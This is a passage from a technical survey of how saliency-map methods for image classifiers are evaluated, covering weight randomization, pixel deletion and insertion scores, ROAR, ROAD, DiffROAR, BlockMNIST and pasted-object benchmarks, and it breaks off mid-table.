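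The two extreme results for guided backpropagation have specific causes. Guided backpropagation differs from the true gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so its score of 7 on this detector is a result for raw gradients. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized network produced a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high even as it shifted across the image. Reporting that a method passed or failed without naming the network can therefore be misleading.

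For the label test, an SSD detector was trained on images of marine debris with random class labels and noise added to the bounding boxes. All the methods passed, though for some objects the maps differed only in intensity and texture.

### What a pass and a failure allow one to conclude

Passing the weight test shows that a method's maps depend at least partly on the network's weights, but little else. If every raw gradient map were shifted 50 pixels to the right, the shifted maps would change with the weights about as much as the originals and pass as easily, but they would highlight the wrong pixels. Grad-CAM passed in the original study, and Draelos and Carin later showed that it can highlight the heart when the evidence is in the lungs. The test also compares maps from different networks, not maps for different classes from the same network, so a method can pass without being able to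 explain why the network scored one class above another.

A failure can be more informative, but only if the map should have changed. Establishing that requires checking that the network's outputs changed, keeping the signs of the scores, and using images in which a trained and a random network would respond to different places. A failure on a photograph of a single object doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights everywhere, but it does mean that nobody can use the method's map of that photograph to tell whether the network has learned anything. Guided backpropagation's map for the network that read the bone X-rays looked the same with random weights, which is enough to rule out the method for debugging a network like that one.

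## Tests that remove pixels or retrain without them

Removal tests check whether a map marks the pixels that affect the network's output, which randomization tests cannot show. An experimenter replaces the pixels that the map ranks highest, runs the network again and records how far the output falls. Bach and colleagues did this with handwritten digits in 2015 by inverting the chosen pixels, and the procedure became known as pixel flipping.

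### Deletion and insertion scores

The insertion and deletion scores that Muzellec and colleagues used to tune FORGrad's filter come from tests of this kind, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularized with RISE. Let $x_{-k}$ be the image after replacing its $k$ top-ranked pixels with a fill value, and let $x_{+k}$ be an image of fill values after restoring those same $k$ pixels. For an image of $n$ pixels and a network output $f$, the scores are

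$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_{+k}).$$

The deletion and insertion scores are each the area under a curve of the network's output, usually the class probability, against the share of pixels removed or restored. Many studies report only the insertion score minus the deletion score. Petsiuk and colleagues filled deleted pixels with zeros but started insertion from a blurred copy of the image.

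The small network's input has two pixels, so its deletion curve has two steps. At the image $(1, 0.5)$ the class score is 4. Blackening pixel 1 lowers the score to 1, and blackening pixel 2 as well lowers it to 0, so the deletion score is $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. The table also shows the results for the opposite order and for a white fill.

| Order of removal | Fill | Class score after one pixel | After both | Deletion score |
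|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1, then pixel 2 | black | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pixel 2, then pixel 1 | black | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Pixel 1, then pixel 2 | white | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Pixel 2, then pixel 1 | white | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Gradient times input ranks pixel 1 first and scores better when removed pixels are replaced with black. DeepLIFT with a white baseline ranks pixel 2 first and scores better when they are replaced with white. The network and the maps are the same in both tests, so the fill value alone determines which map looks more faithful.

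The result also depends on whether the test measures a class's score or its probability. With the second class from earlier, blackening pixel 1 lowers the first class's score from 4 to 1 but raises its probability from 0.62 to 0.73, because the second class's score falls even more.

### Why the two scores can disagree

Deletion favours evidence that is necessary for a high class score, whereas insertion favours evidence that is enough by itself to raise it. Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C. The network adds 3 to the class score if A and C are both visible, as with two halves of an object that it recognizes only as a whole, and adds 2 if B is visible. Removing A or C first lowers the score by 3, while removing B first lowers it by only 2, so deletion favours A and C. Insertion favours B, because showing B first raises the score by 2, while showing A or C first leaves it at 0.

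| Order | Class scores during deletion | Deletion score | Class scores during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 2, 5 | 2.33 |
| B, A, C | 3, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2, 2, 5 | 3.00 |
| A, C, B | 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0, 3, 5 | 2.67 |

The best deletion order starts with A, because removing either half of the object loses 3 points. The best insertion order starts with B, because adding only half of the object gains nothing. No single ranking is therefore best on both scores, even though the network's behavior is fully known in this example.

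Any single ranking relies on the assumption that the best set of $n$ pixels to keep is contained in the best set of $n+1$. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) call this monotonicity in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, and concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many real models. The example also breaks this assumption, since the best single region to keep is B but the best pair is A and C.

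Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, provide some evidence that, for large networks, a single ranking of regions does not give the best set at every size. They cut each photograph into 64 regions and searched for the best small set to keep. On average, only 43% of the best four regions they found were also among the top four of the best six. They tested a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. Their search was also random, so part of the mismatch may come from better sets that it missed.

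### A damaged image is also an unfamiliar one

Blacking out pixels removes evidence from a photograph, but it also makes the photograph unlike anything in the training data. The network's output may therefore fall because of the damage and not because of the lost evidence, as removal tests assume. For example, the border of a black square is an edge, and many filters respond to edges. A map could then score well by picking the pixels whose replacement creates the most disruptive pattern.

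Removing pixels in a random order shows how large this effect can be, since the order contains no information about the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* includes this control for a breast MRI classifier. The classifier is a vision transformer, so the experimenter can leave patches out of the computation instead of painting over them. The table gives deletion scores, so lower is better.

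| Order of removal | Black fill | White fill | Darkest value in the image | Patches excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

The black and white fills lie far outside the range of intensities in the scans. With black, a random removal order does about as well as the two saliency methods, and it scores better than HiResCAM when patches are excluded. The black fill lowers the network's confidence so much that the order of removal hardly matters. With less extreme replacements, the scores distinguish the methods from a random order and from each other.

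Convolutional networks process every position, so an experimenter must fill removed patches with something. Møller and colleagues compared fills on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, using insertion minus deletion as the score. When insertion and deletion used the same fill, RISE scored higher than integrated gradients with noise (0.266 against 0.138), zeros (0.267 against 0.191) and blur (0.198 against 0.160). They conclude that the ranking appears stable. However, their main results for the same network follow the standard practice of mixing fills, with blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. This reverses the order, with integrated gradients scoring 0.332 and RISE 0.253.

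The size of the removed pieces also affects the ranking. Suppose a map gives one patch of four pixels the scores 10, 0, 0 and 0, and another patch 3, 3, 3 and 3. A test that removes single pixels starts in the first patch, but a test that removes whole patches by total score starts with the second, because its total is 12 and the first patch's is 10. Large patches average out the pixel-to-pixel variation in a raw gradient map, but they change Grad-CAM's maps little because those are already smooth. Removing small patches leaves scattered holes, and a convolutional network may still recognize most of the object around them.

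Evaluators must also choose which class the map explains. Some methods for transformers produce one map for all classes, so *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* made comparable versions of the class-specific methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. In these versions, with patches excluded, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while HiResCAM's barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421, so Grad-CAM went from the better of the two to the worse. The averaged versions also used absolute gradients, so averaging may not explain the whole change. Even so, comparing a class-specific map with one that isn't specific to any class partly measures access to the class label.

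### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to eliminate the problem of unfamiliar images by making the damage familiar. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
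3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

If the map ranked the informative pixels highest, the retrained network should have low accuracy. Its training images had the same kind of holes, so the holes should no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar. The control again removes the same number of pixels, chosen at random.

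As a control, Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images at random and retrained a ResNet-50 on them. Accuracy fell surprisingly little, from about 76.7% to about 63.5%. Most of the information about the class had survived, because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other. When a network that has not been retrained fails on such images, much of the failure must therefore come from their unfamiliar appearance.

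Raw gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. Removing the pixels these methods ranked highest left the retrained network with as much accuracy as removing pixels at random, or more. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants did much better than random: VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient $g_j$ before averaging. The two are closely related, since for each pixel

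$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j^2 = \Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j\Bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g).$$

The first term on the right is the square of the SmoothGrad value, and the second is VarGrad. Ordinary SmoothGrad did badly and VarGrad did well, so the variance probably provides most of the benefit. Both successful methods need many passes, so the ROAR results are some of the strongest evidence against single-pass maps of individual pixels.

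### What retraining measures

ROAR measures the accuracy of a newly trained network, not the one that the maps explain. Suppose that the original network recognizes cars only by their front wheel, and a map correctly marks that wheel. After the experimenter removes the front wheel from every image, the new network learns to use the rear wheel and keeps its accuracy. ROAR then gives a faithful map a poor result. The test measures whether the marked pixels hold information about the class that the rest of the image does not repeat, which depends on the dataset as much as on the network.

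The objection weakens ROAR's negative results more than its positive ones. A method that does about as well as a random ranking may still have marked evidence that the original network used, if a retrained network could replace that evidence with information from the remaining pixels. If removing a method's top pixels greatly reduces accuracy, those pixels must have held information that a retrained network could not find elsewhere, although the original network may not have used it.

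Another problem is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) noted in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If a map marks the outline of a bird, filling the marked pixels with one colour leaves a bird-shaped hole. The retrained network can learn to recognize birds from that shape, so accuracy stays high and the map seems to have missed the evidence. This would lower the scores of maps that follow outlines closely, such as those from guided backpropagation, more than the scores of maps of scattered points.

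Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the holes hard to see. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{direct}} x_j + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{diagonal}} x_j + \text{noise}.$$

A pixel has four direct neighbours, which share a side with it, and four diagonal ones, which share a corner, so the weights add up to 1. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. If the direct neighbours of a single missing pixel all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ before noise is added.

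The holes are less visible in ROAD, so the network has less need to adapt to them, and ROAD skips the retraining. It therefore tests the original network, which answers the objection about the wheels. ROAD also takes up to 99% less computation than ROAR, because it only runs an existing network instead of training new ones for every method and every share of removed pixels.

Rong and colleagues judged the tests by how consistently they ranked saliency methods. An experimenter can remove the most or least important pixels first, and can retrain the network or not. These choices produced conflicting rankings when the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour. The rankings agreed much better when the new filling procedure was used.

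Such agreement shows that one source of conflict is gone, but not that the remaining ranking is correct. The filling procedure is also biased. It restores a single missing pixel almost perfectly from its surroundings, so removing scattered pixels removes very little evidence. A large missing area becomes a smooth blur that real photographs seldom contain. Grainy maps may therefore score poorly even if they mark the pixels to which the network is most sensitive.

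### How well the scores agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied a standard idea from psychological testing to these scores. If a score measures the quality of a saliency method, the methods should rank in roughly the same order on different images, just as different examiners should rank the same students alike. They found that the scores could be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, so an average over a dataset may hide that one method does better than another on some images and worse on others. According to Møller and colleagues' summary, the results also depended on the fill, the number of steps and whether removal started from the top or the bottom of the ranking.

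Later tables show the same disagreement between scores. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) scored 14 existing methods on ResNet50 and ImageNet with ten metrics. Integrated gradients ranked first on deletion and tenth on insertion, while guided backpropagation ranked thirteenth and third, respectively. Across all 14 methods, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.7, so a method that did well on one usually did badly on the other.

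In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and Mcmillan (2025) compared 11 existing methods on the same network and dataset, and their results also give a correlation of about −0.7. But the studies disagree about which methods do well on insertion and which do well on deletion. Zhang and Mcmillan ranked Grad-CAM second on insertion and sixth on deletion, while Guo and colleagues ranked it eleventh on insertion and second on deletion. The cause is uncertain because the two studies differ in more than one setting. For example, Guo and colleagues score patches instead of pixels.

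Averaging ranks over many metrics does not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues average over ten, but four of these rank the methods almost identically because all four remove the most important parts first. One of the four, region perturbation, is the average fall in the output, so for any method it should equal the average original probability minus the deletion score. The two scores add up to between 0.741 and 0.744 for all 14 methods, so the second adds no information to the first, yet both count fully toward the average rank.

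Other metrics contribute mostly noise. On faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of patches, all 14 methods score between −0.041 and 0.057. Ranking the methods spreads these scores over places 1 to 14, and those places count as much as ones based on real differences on another metric.

DeepFaith, a network that Guo and colleagues train to produce maps, has the best average rank. It was trained on maps that had passed a filter based on the same ten metrics. Its region perturbation and deletion scores also add up to 0.783, not 0.743. If the original probability explains the difference, DeepFaith was scored on images that were easier for the classifier, and its lead over the other methods is partly an artefact.

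Guo and colleagues also prove that one map can be optimal on all ten metrics if its scores match the effects of removal as well as possible for every group of regions. The image with regions A, B and C shows why such a map may not exist. Removing A alone causes a drop of 3 points and removing B alone causes a drop of 2, so A should have the higher score. But removing A and C together causes a drop of 3, while removing B and C causes a drop of 5, so B should have the higher score. The conflict between metrics therefore comes partly from how networks combine evidence, and better experimental technique can only partly reduce it.

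### Maps built to win the test

If insertion and deletion measured faithfulness well, a map optimized for them should be an excellent explanation. Three recent studies optimized maps for these metrics, using different algorithms.

Gu and colleagues improve on a greedy search, which starts from an empty image and repeatedly adds whichever of the 64 regions raises the target output most. On photographs that ResNet-101 classifies correctly, the greedy order had an insertion score of 0.841 and a deletion score of 0.130, compared with 0.466 and 0.375 for the raw gradient. The search took about 4,080 forward passes per image. Starting it from a good set of eight regions reduced the passes to about 3,730 and raised the insertion score to 0.848, but the deletion score worsened to 0.142.

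Møller and colleagues train a second network to predict the ranking of an image's pixels. During training, the software keeps a random number of the highest-ranked pixels, and the loss is lower when the original classifier remains confident. Since a ranking changes in jumps, they add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation for the gradients. Training for ResNet50 took 700 seconds with 10,000 images. Afterwards the method, called Ra-NEM, needs only a forward pass through the two networks, which takes about 0.003 seconds per image. It predicts the effect of removing pixels without removing any from the image being explained, and Møller and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes highlights the wrong areas.

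Zhang and Mcmillan optimize the insertion curve of each image directly, and their results show that a high insertion score does not guarantee a good map. On ResNet50, the unrestricted version of their method reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but its maps looked like noise and its deletion score, 0.207, was the worst in the comparison. They also report 92–98% spurious attributions on blank images.

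They explain this as rerouting, in which the optimizer finds a pattern of pixels that produces the right output through feature detectors that the original image did not activate. To prevent it, they block optimization steps that would push the activations away from their original values. The restricted versions had 0–0.4% spurious attributions on blank images. The best of them still beat Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.626) and deletion (0.093).

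Similar activations are a reasonable sign, but not proof, that the network is still using the same evidence. Removing most of an image has to change many activations, even if the remaining pixels are the ones that mattered. The blank images are more convincing because they show that a process that finds "evidence" where there is none can also produce maps with very high insertion scores. A high score is therefore better evidence for methods that were not designed to maximize it, which include most single-pass methods.

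### Single-pass and many-pass methods compared

The next table shows how much lower the faster methods score on convolutional networks. The score is insertion minus deletion, and higher is better. Møller and colleagues measured it on 1,000 ImageNet images, using blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. The last column is the time to compute one map on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Method | Passes | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | Seconds per map, ResNet50 |
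|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | single | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.007 |
| Grad-CAM++ | single | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.009 |
| Integrated gradients | many | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.046 |
| RISE | many | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 9.235 |
| Ra-NEM | single forward pass after training | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.003 |

On ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ gets 85% of RISE's score in about a thousandth of the time. It gets 94% of RISE's score on VGG16 and beats RISE on ConvNeXt. The raw gradient scores lower than Grad-CAM++, but integrated gradients is hardly better than the raw gradient on ResNet50 and VGG16. Ra-NEM has the highest score on two of the networks, but it scores well below Grad-CAM++ on VGG16, even though it was trained for this test.

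Separate insertion and deletion scores show where the losses occur. All values in the following table are for ResNet50 on ImageNet. A dash means the study did not report the method.

| Method | Passes | Insertion, Zhang and Mcmillan | Deletion, Zhang and Mcmillan | Insertion, Guo and colleagues | Deletion, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | single | 0.257 | 0.125 | 0.365 | 0.115 |
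| Gradient times input | single | – | – | 0.373 | 0.101 |
| Guided backpropagation | single | – | – | 0.513 | 0.250 |
| DeepLIFT | single, plus a baseline | – | – | 0.526 | 0.232 |
| Relevance propagation | single | – | – | 0.450 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM | single | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.367 | 0.088 |
| Grad-CAM++ | single | 0.553 | 0.142 | 0.449 | 0.116 |
| SmoothGrad | many | 0.395 | 0.117 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | many | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.368 | 0.078 |
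| RISE | many | 0.480 | 0.125 | – | – |
| Occlusion | many | – | – | 0.507 | 0.285 |

Relevance propagation does well on both scores, which is rare in this table. The version tested here uses a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, so the result does not apply to the z-rule. Occlusion does badly on deletion even though it directly measures the effect of removal. Its patches were 50 pixels wide, so its ranking is very coarse.

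In Zhang and Mcmillan's results, Grad-CAM scores clearly better than RISE on insertion and only slightly worse on deletion. The raw gradient ties with RISE on deletion, but its insertion score is little more than half of RISE's. As in the FORGrad results, grainy maps may score low on insertion partly because networks recognize scattered pixels poorly.

Values are comparable only within a column, because results differ between studies even for the same network and score. For insertion minus deletion on ResNet50, Møller and colleagues reported 0.40 for the raw gradient and Zhang and Mcmillan reported 0.13, while Muzellec and colleagues reported 0.18 for the unfiltered gradient. These gaps are as large as most differences between methods within one study.

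None of these comparisons of convolutional networks includes a random order of removal. ROAR and the MRI results make this a serious omission. Without that baseline, a raw gradient score of 0.396 could be far better than chance or only slightly better.

Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, build a detailed map from the forward pass alone. They measure how much information the activations carry at each position, just before each point where the network reduces its resolution, and combine the results. They report accuracy similar to or better than that of detailed gradient methods, with much less computation. The activations don't depend on the class being explained, so they make the map class-specific by combining it with Grad-CAM, using it in place of guided backpropagation. As in guided Grad-CAM, the fine detail is then the same for every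 class.

For convolutional networks, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ usually do only slightly worse than RISE on these scores, and sometimes no worse. Raw gradient maps do much worse than RISE, mainly on insertion. The 64-region search does far better than both RISE and the raw gradient, with an insertion score on ResNet-101 of 0.841, compared with 0.622 for RISE and 0.466 for the raw gradient. Because the search optimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures, its lead shows how high a ranking can score but doesn't measure how much less faithful the other maps are.

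## Tests against regions known to matter

In removal tests, experimenters infer which pixels matter from how a network responds to damaged images. If they build the network or the dataset themselves, they can know in advance, at least partly, which pixels matter and check the saliency map against that knowledge.

### A region with no path to the score

The surest way to know that a region doesn't matter is to cut its connection to the score. Suppose an image consists of two photographs side by side. Two copies of the same convolutional layers process them separately, and the class score depends only on the features of the left photograph. No pixel on the right can change this score, so any saliency there is a mistake.

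Most single-pass methods pass this test automatically because they follow the network's connections backwards. Raw gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and the z+ rule all assign exactly zero to the pixels on the right. Passing therefore doesn't show how well these methods rank the pixels on the left.

Grad-CAM can fail because it averages the gradient over the whole feature map. In the table, the joined feature map has one cell per photograph, and the score is twice the left activation.

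| | Left photograph | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, with an average gradient of 1 | 1 | 3 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM highlights the disconnected photograph more than the photograph that produced the score. This is the most extreme example of the problem Draelos and Carin attribute to averaging gradients.

### A planted cue and shuffled labels

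In an ordinary network every pixel can affect the score, so the training data must determine what the network uses. One approach is to plant a cue that reveals the label. For example, a cancer centre might stamp the time on its X-rays while a general hospital does not. A network trained on both sources could then detect cancer partly by looking for the stamp.

A network may not use a cue that perfectly predicts the label, because the original evidence is still in the image. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on these images could reach high accuracy using either the animal or the background alone, but the dataset's creators assumed that a correct map should highlight only the background.

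They solve this by first weakening the link between the original images and their labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a cue to the image that depends on the new label. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ and 200 test images, its chance of reaching 95% is about $10^{-44}$, so a network that does reach 95% must be using the cue.

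The absence of a cue can also be informative. Suppose every positive image has a watermark at the top and every negative image has one at the bottom. The network could recognize negative images by the empty top edge, so a map that highlights this edge would be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore count saliency anywhere that a cue could appear in the image. If $F$ is this region and $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, its share of the map is

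$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of easily confused bird species, with 1,000 training photographs per species. The cue was a watermark, blurring, pixel noise or a change in brightness or hue, and it appeared in only one class. With $r = 0.5$, about 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, the region's share should have been close to 1.

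None of the five methods tested (raw gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered images) consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. How well each method did also depended on the kind of cue.

These results are a warning for anyone who uses maps to search for unknown artefacts, but a share of 1 is a very strict standard for raw gradients. If a watermark covers 1% of an image, and each of its pixels has a derivative of 1 while every other pixel has a derivative of 0.01, the watermark's share is only about 50%, even though it would stand out clearly in the map. High accuracy also shows only that the cue decides most labels. The birds' feathers may still shift the class score slightly without changing the label, and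 a faithful map should then give them some saliency.

### BlockMNIST

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the position of the informative region varies between images. Each image has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains an uninformative square pattern that is the same in both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in either position.

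Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and a fully connected network on these images, with and without adversarial training. All the networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. With ordinary training, the raw gradient maps still highlighted both blocks. With adversarial training, they highlighted only the digit. Accuracy can't explain this difference, since all the networks were equally accurate.

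Shah and colleagues call the cause feature leakage, meaning that an image's map can highlight places where other images have their evidence as well as the place where that image has its own. To test this, they trained networks on a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The ordinary networks' maps then highlighted the digit and left out the pattern. These networks fell to about 55% accuracy when the digit was at the bottom, so they had learned to use only the top of the image.

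They also ruled out leftovers from the random starting weights as the cause. On four ordinary image datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and were uncorrelated with them.

### Why the gradient leaks

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simpler problem. In a simplified version of it, an image has ten positions, each holding a single number instead of a block. One of the first five positions, chosen at random, holds the label as +1 or −1, and the other nine hold 0. The proof covers longer blocks and a little noise. It shows that among ReLU networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer that separate the classes by the widest margin, at least one has gradients of equal size at all five positions where the label can appear and zero at the other five.

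In the simplified problem, the network from the proof computes, up to a constant factor,

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-s), \qquad s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5.$$

The score depends only on the sum of the first five numbers, so all five have the same derivative in every image. These derivatives correctly measure sensitivity, because placing a label at an empty position would change the score. But they don't show which position produced the score in a given image.

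Gradient times input gives the right contributions in this example because the empty positions have the value 0. In BlockMNIST, the uninformative pattern contains bright pixels, so multiplying by the input does not remove the gradients there. Shah and colleagues tested integrated gradients, relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion on the ordinary networks, and all five highlighted both blocks. On the ResNet18, relevance propagation sometimes highlighted only the pattern. It still highlighted the pattern when the digit was always at the top.

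The occlusion result suggests that the pattern isn't entirely irrelevant to these networks. Occlusion measures a change in the output, so the pattern may affect the class score without changing the predicted label. The check with blacked-out patterns looked only at predictions, so it would have missed such an effect.

A small calculation shows how adversarial training can prevent leakage. Shah and colleagues trained a network on the ten-number problem against attacks that could change each number by up to 0.35. An attacker could then shift the sum $s$ by up to $5 \times 0.35 = 1.75$, enough to reverse its sign. A network that relies on the sum would fail, but the following one would not:

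$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.5)\bigr].$$

An empty position can only take values between -0.35 and 0.35, so it contributes nothing, while the labelled position keeps a magnitude of at least 0.65. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the labelled position. The network that Shah and colleagues trained had the same kind of map, though possibly for a different reason. They do not determine how adversarial training removes leakage from larger networks.

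### DiffROAR

For ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the right regions, Shah and colleagues extended ROAR, which removes pixels and retrains the network. Their version keeps only the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, sets the rest to zero and trains a new network. It does the same with the $k$% of pixels with the smallest gradients, then compares the two accuracies:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

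A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means pixels with small gradients were more useful for classification than pixels with large ones.

The raw gradients of ordinary ResNets scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when $k$ was less than 40. Fully connected networks scored above zero on photographs of house numbers and near zero on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and stronger attacks during training raised their scores further.

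The size of the effect varied among three other convolutional networks. With 20% of the pixels kept, DenseNet121 scored about −5 percentage points, Inception V3 about 2 and VGG11 about 1. Adversarial training raised all three to roughly 15 percentage points.

DiffROAR has the same two weaknesses as ROAR. The retrained network may use different evidence from the original, and the shape of the kept region can reveal the class. Maps from adversarially trained networks often follow the outline of the object, so a retrained network could recognize the object from that alone. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but an outline would be visible against noise too. BlockMNIST avoids both problems because it requires no retraining, and it also shows a benefit from adversarial training.

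### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used more realistic images. They cut out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into photographs of ten kinds of scene. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene, giving 100,000 images. They trained one ResNet50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

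Yang and Kim had the original scene photographs, so they could remove an object without leaving a hole. Removing it raised the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5% and lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance. The object therefore matters much more to the object network than to the scene network. They don't claim to know exactly how important any pixel is, only that saliency maps should reflect this difference.

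They made three comparisons:

- The same object should get a higher average score from the object network than from the scene network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the pixel-scoring methods, followed by SmoothGrad.
- In the scene network, the object should get a lower score than the piece of scene it covers. Grad-CAM and raw gradients did this most often.
- Adding an object that doesn't change the output should hardly change the saliency at that place. For most methods other than Grad-CAM and raw gradients, the saliency changed by more than 10% in over 80% of the images.

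For the third comparison, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into a scene and adjusted its pixels slightly so that the network would ignore it, leaving the class scores nearly the same as without the dog. In one example, the vector of scores had a length of 31.9 and moved by a distance of only 0.2. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation still clearly highlighted the dog. But a change in the map is not always an error, because methods that measure contribution assign the output to whatever is in the image, and a dog can contain evidence for and against a class that cancels out.

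Another experiment varied how useful the dog was for identifying the scene. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When at least seven of the ten kinds of scene contained dogs, removing it made almost no difference. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in its usefulness, while guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges every time.

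Zhou and colleagues object that a network in such a dataset could always classify the scene from the background alone. However, the measured loss of 19 percentage points shows that the network relied on the dog for some images. The objection would be serious if the only evidence were that dogs and labels went together.

In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) repeated the first two comparisons with 53 kinds of object, 100 kinds of scene and about 2.6 million training images. They added a measure based on the object's share of the total saliency, because Grad-CAM gives high scores to everything. Each cell in the table lists ResNet50 first and VGG16 second. The last column shows the share of images in which the scene network's map gave the object a higher score than the part of the scene it covered.

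| Method | Difference in the object's average score (higher is better) | Difference in the object's share of the map (higher is better) | Object scored above the scene (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.071 / 0.088 | 0.310 / 0.666 | 0.005 / 0.006 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.024 / 0.051 | 0.301 / 0.630 | 0.201 / 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.046 / 0.048 | 0.285 / 0.633 | 0.112 / 0.124 |
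| Grad-CAM | 0.492 / 0.320 | 0.205 / 0.693 | 0.090 / 0.196 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 0.268 / 0.231 | 0.653 / 0.774 | 0.203 / 0.283 |

On ResNet50, Grad-CAM has the best result in the first column and the worst in the second. Its maps for this network have only 7 × 7 cells, which causes much of the saliency to spill over the edges of the object. On VGG16, where its maps have 14 × 14 cells, Grad-CAM ranks second by share.

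Raw gradients almost never scored an ignored object above the scene behind it, which agrees with Yang and Kim's finding. This is compatible with the BlockMNIST result because the digit in BlockMNIST could have been where the uninformative pattern was, whereas a network trained to classify scenes does not need to detect any particular object. The difference suggests that raw gradients can be good at leaving out things the network never uses but poor at leaving out places it uses only in other images.

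Li and colleagues also found that rankings changed when the same network was trained with different settings, and they doubt that a ranking from composite images applies to other datasets.

### When several maps are right

Even complete knowledge of a dataset may not determine a single correct map. Suppose images belong to a class if they contain at least one of two cues, and a particular image contains both. The table shows three small networks that correctly output 1 for this image, with the values each method assigns to the two cues. The baseline image has neither cue.

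| Network | Raw gradient | Occlusion, one cue at a time | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
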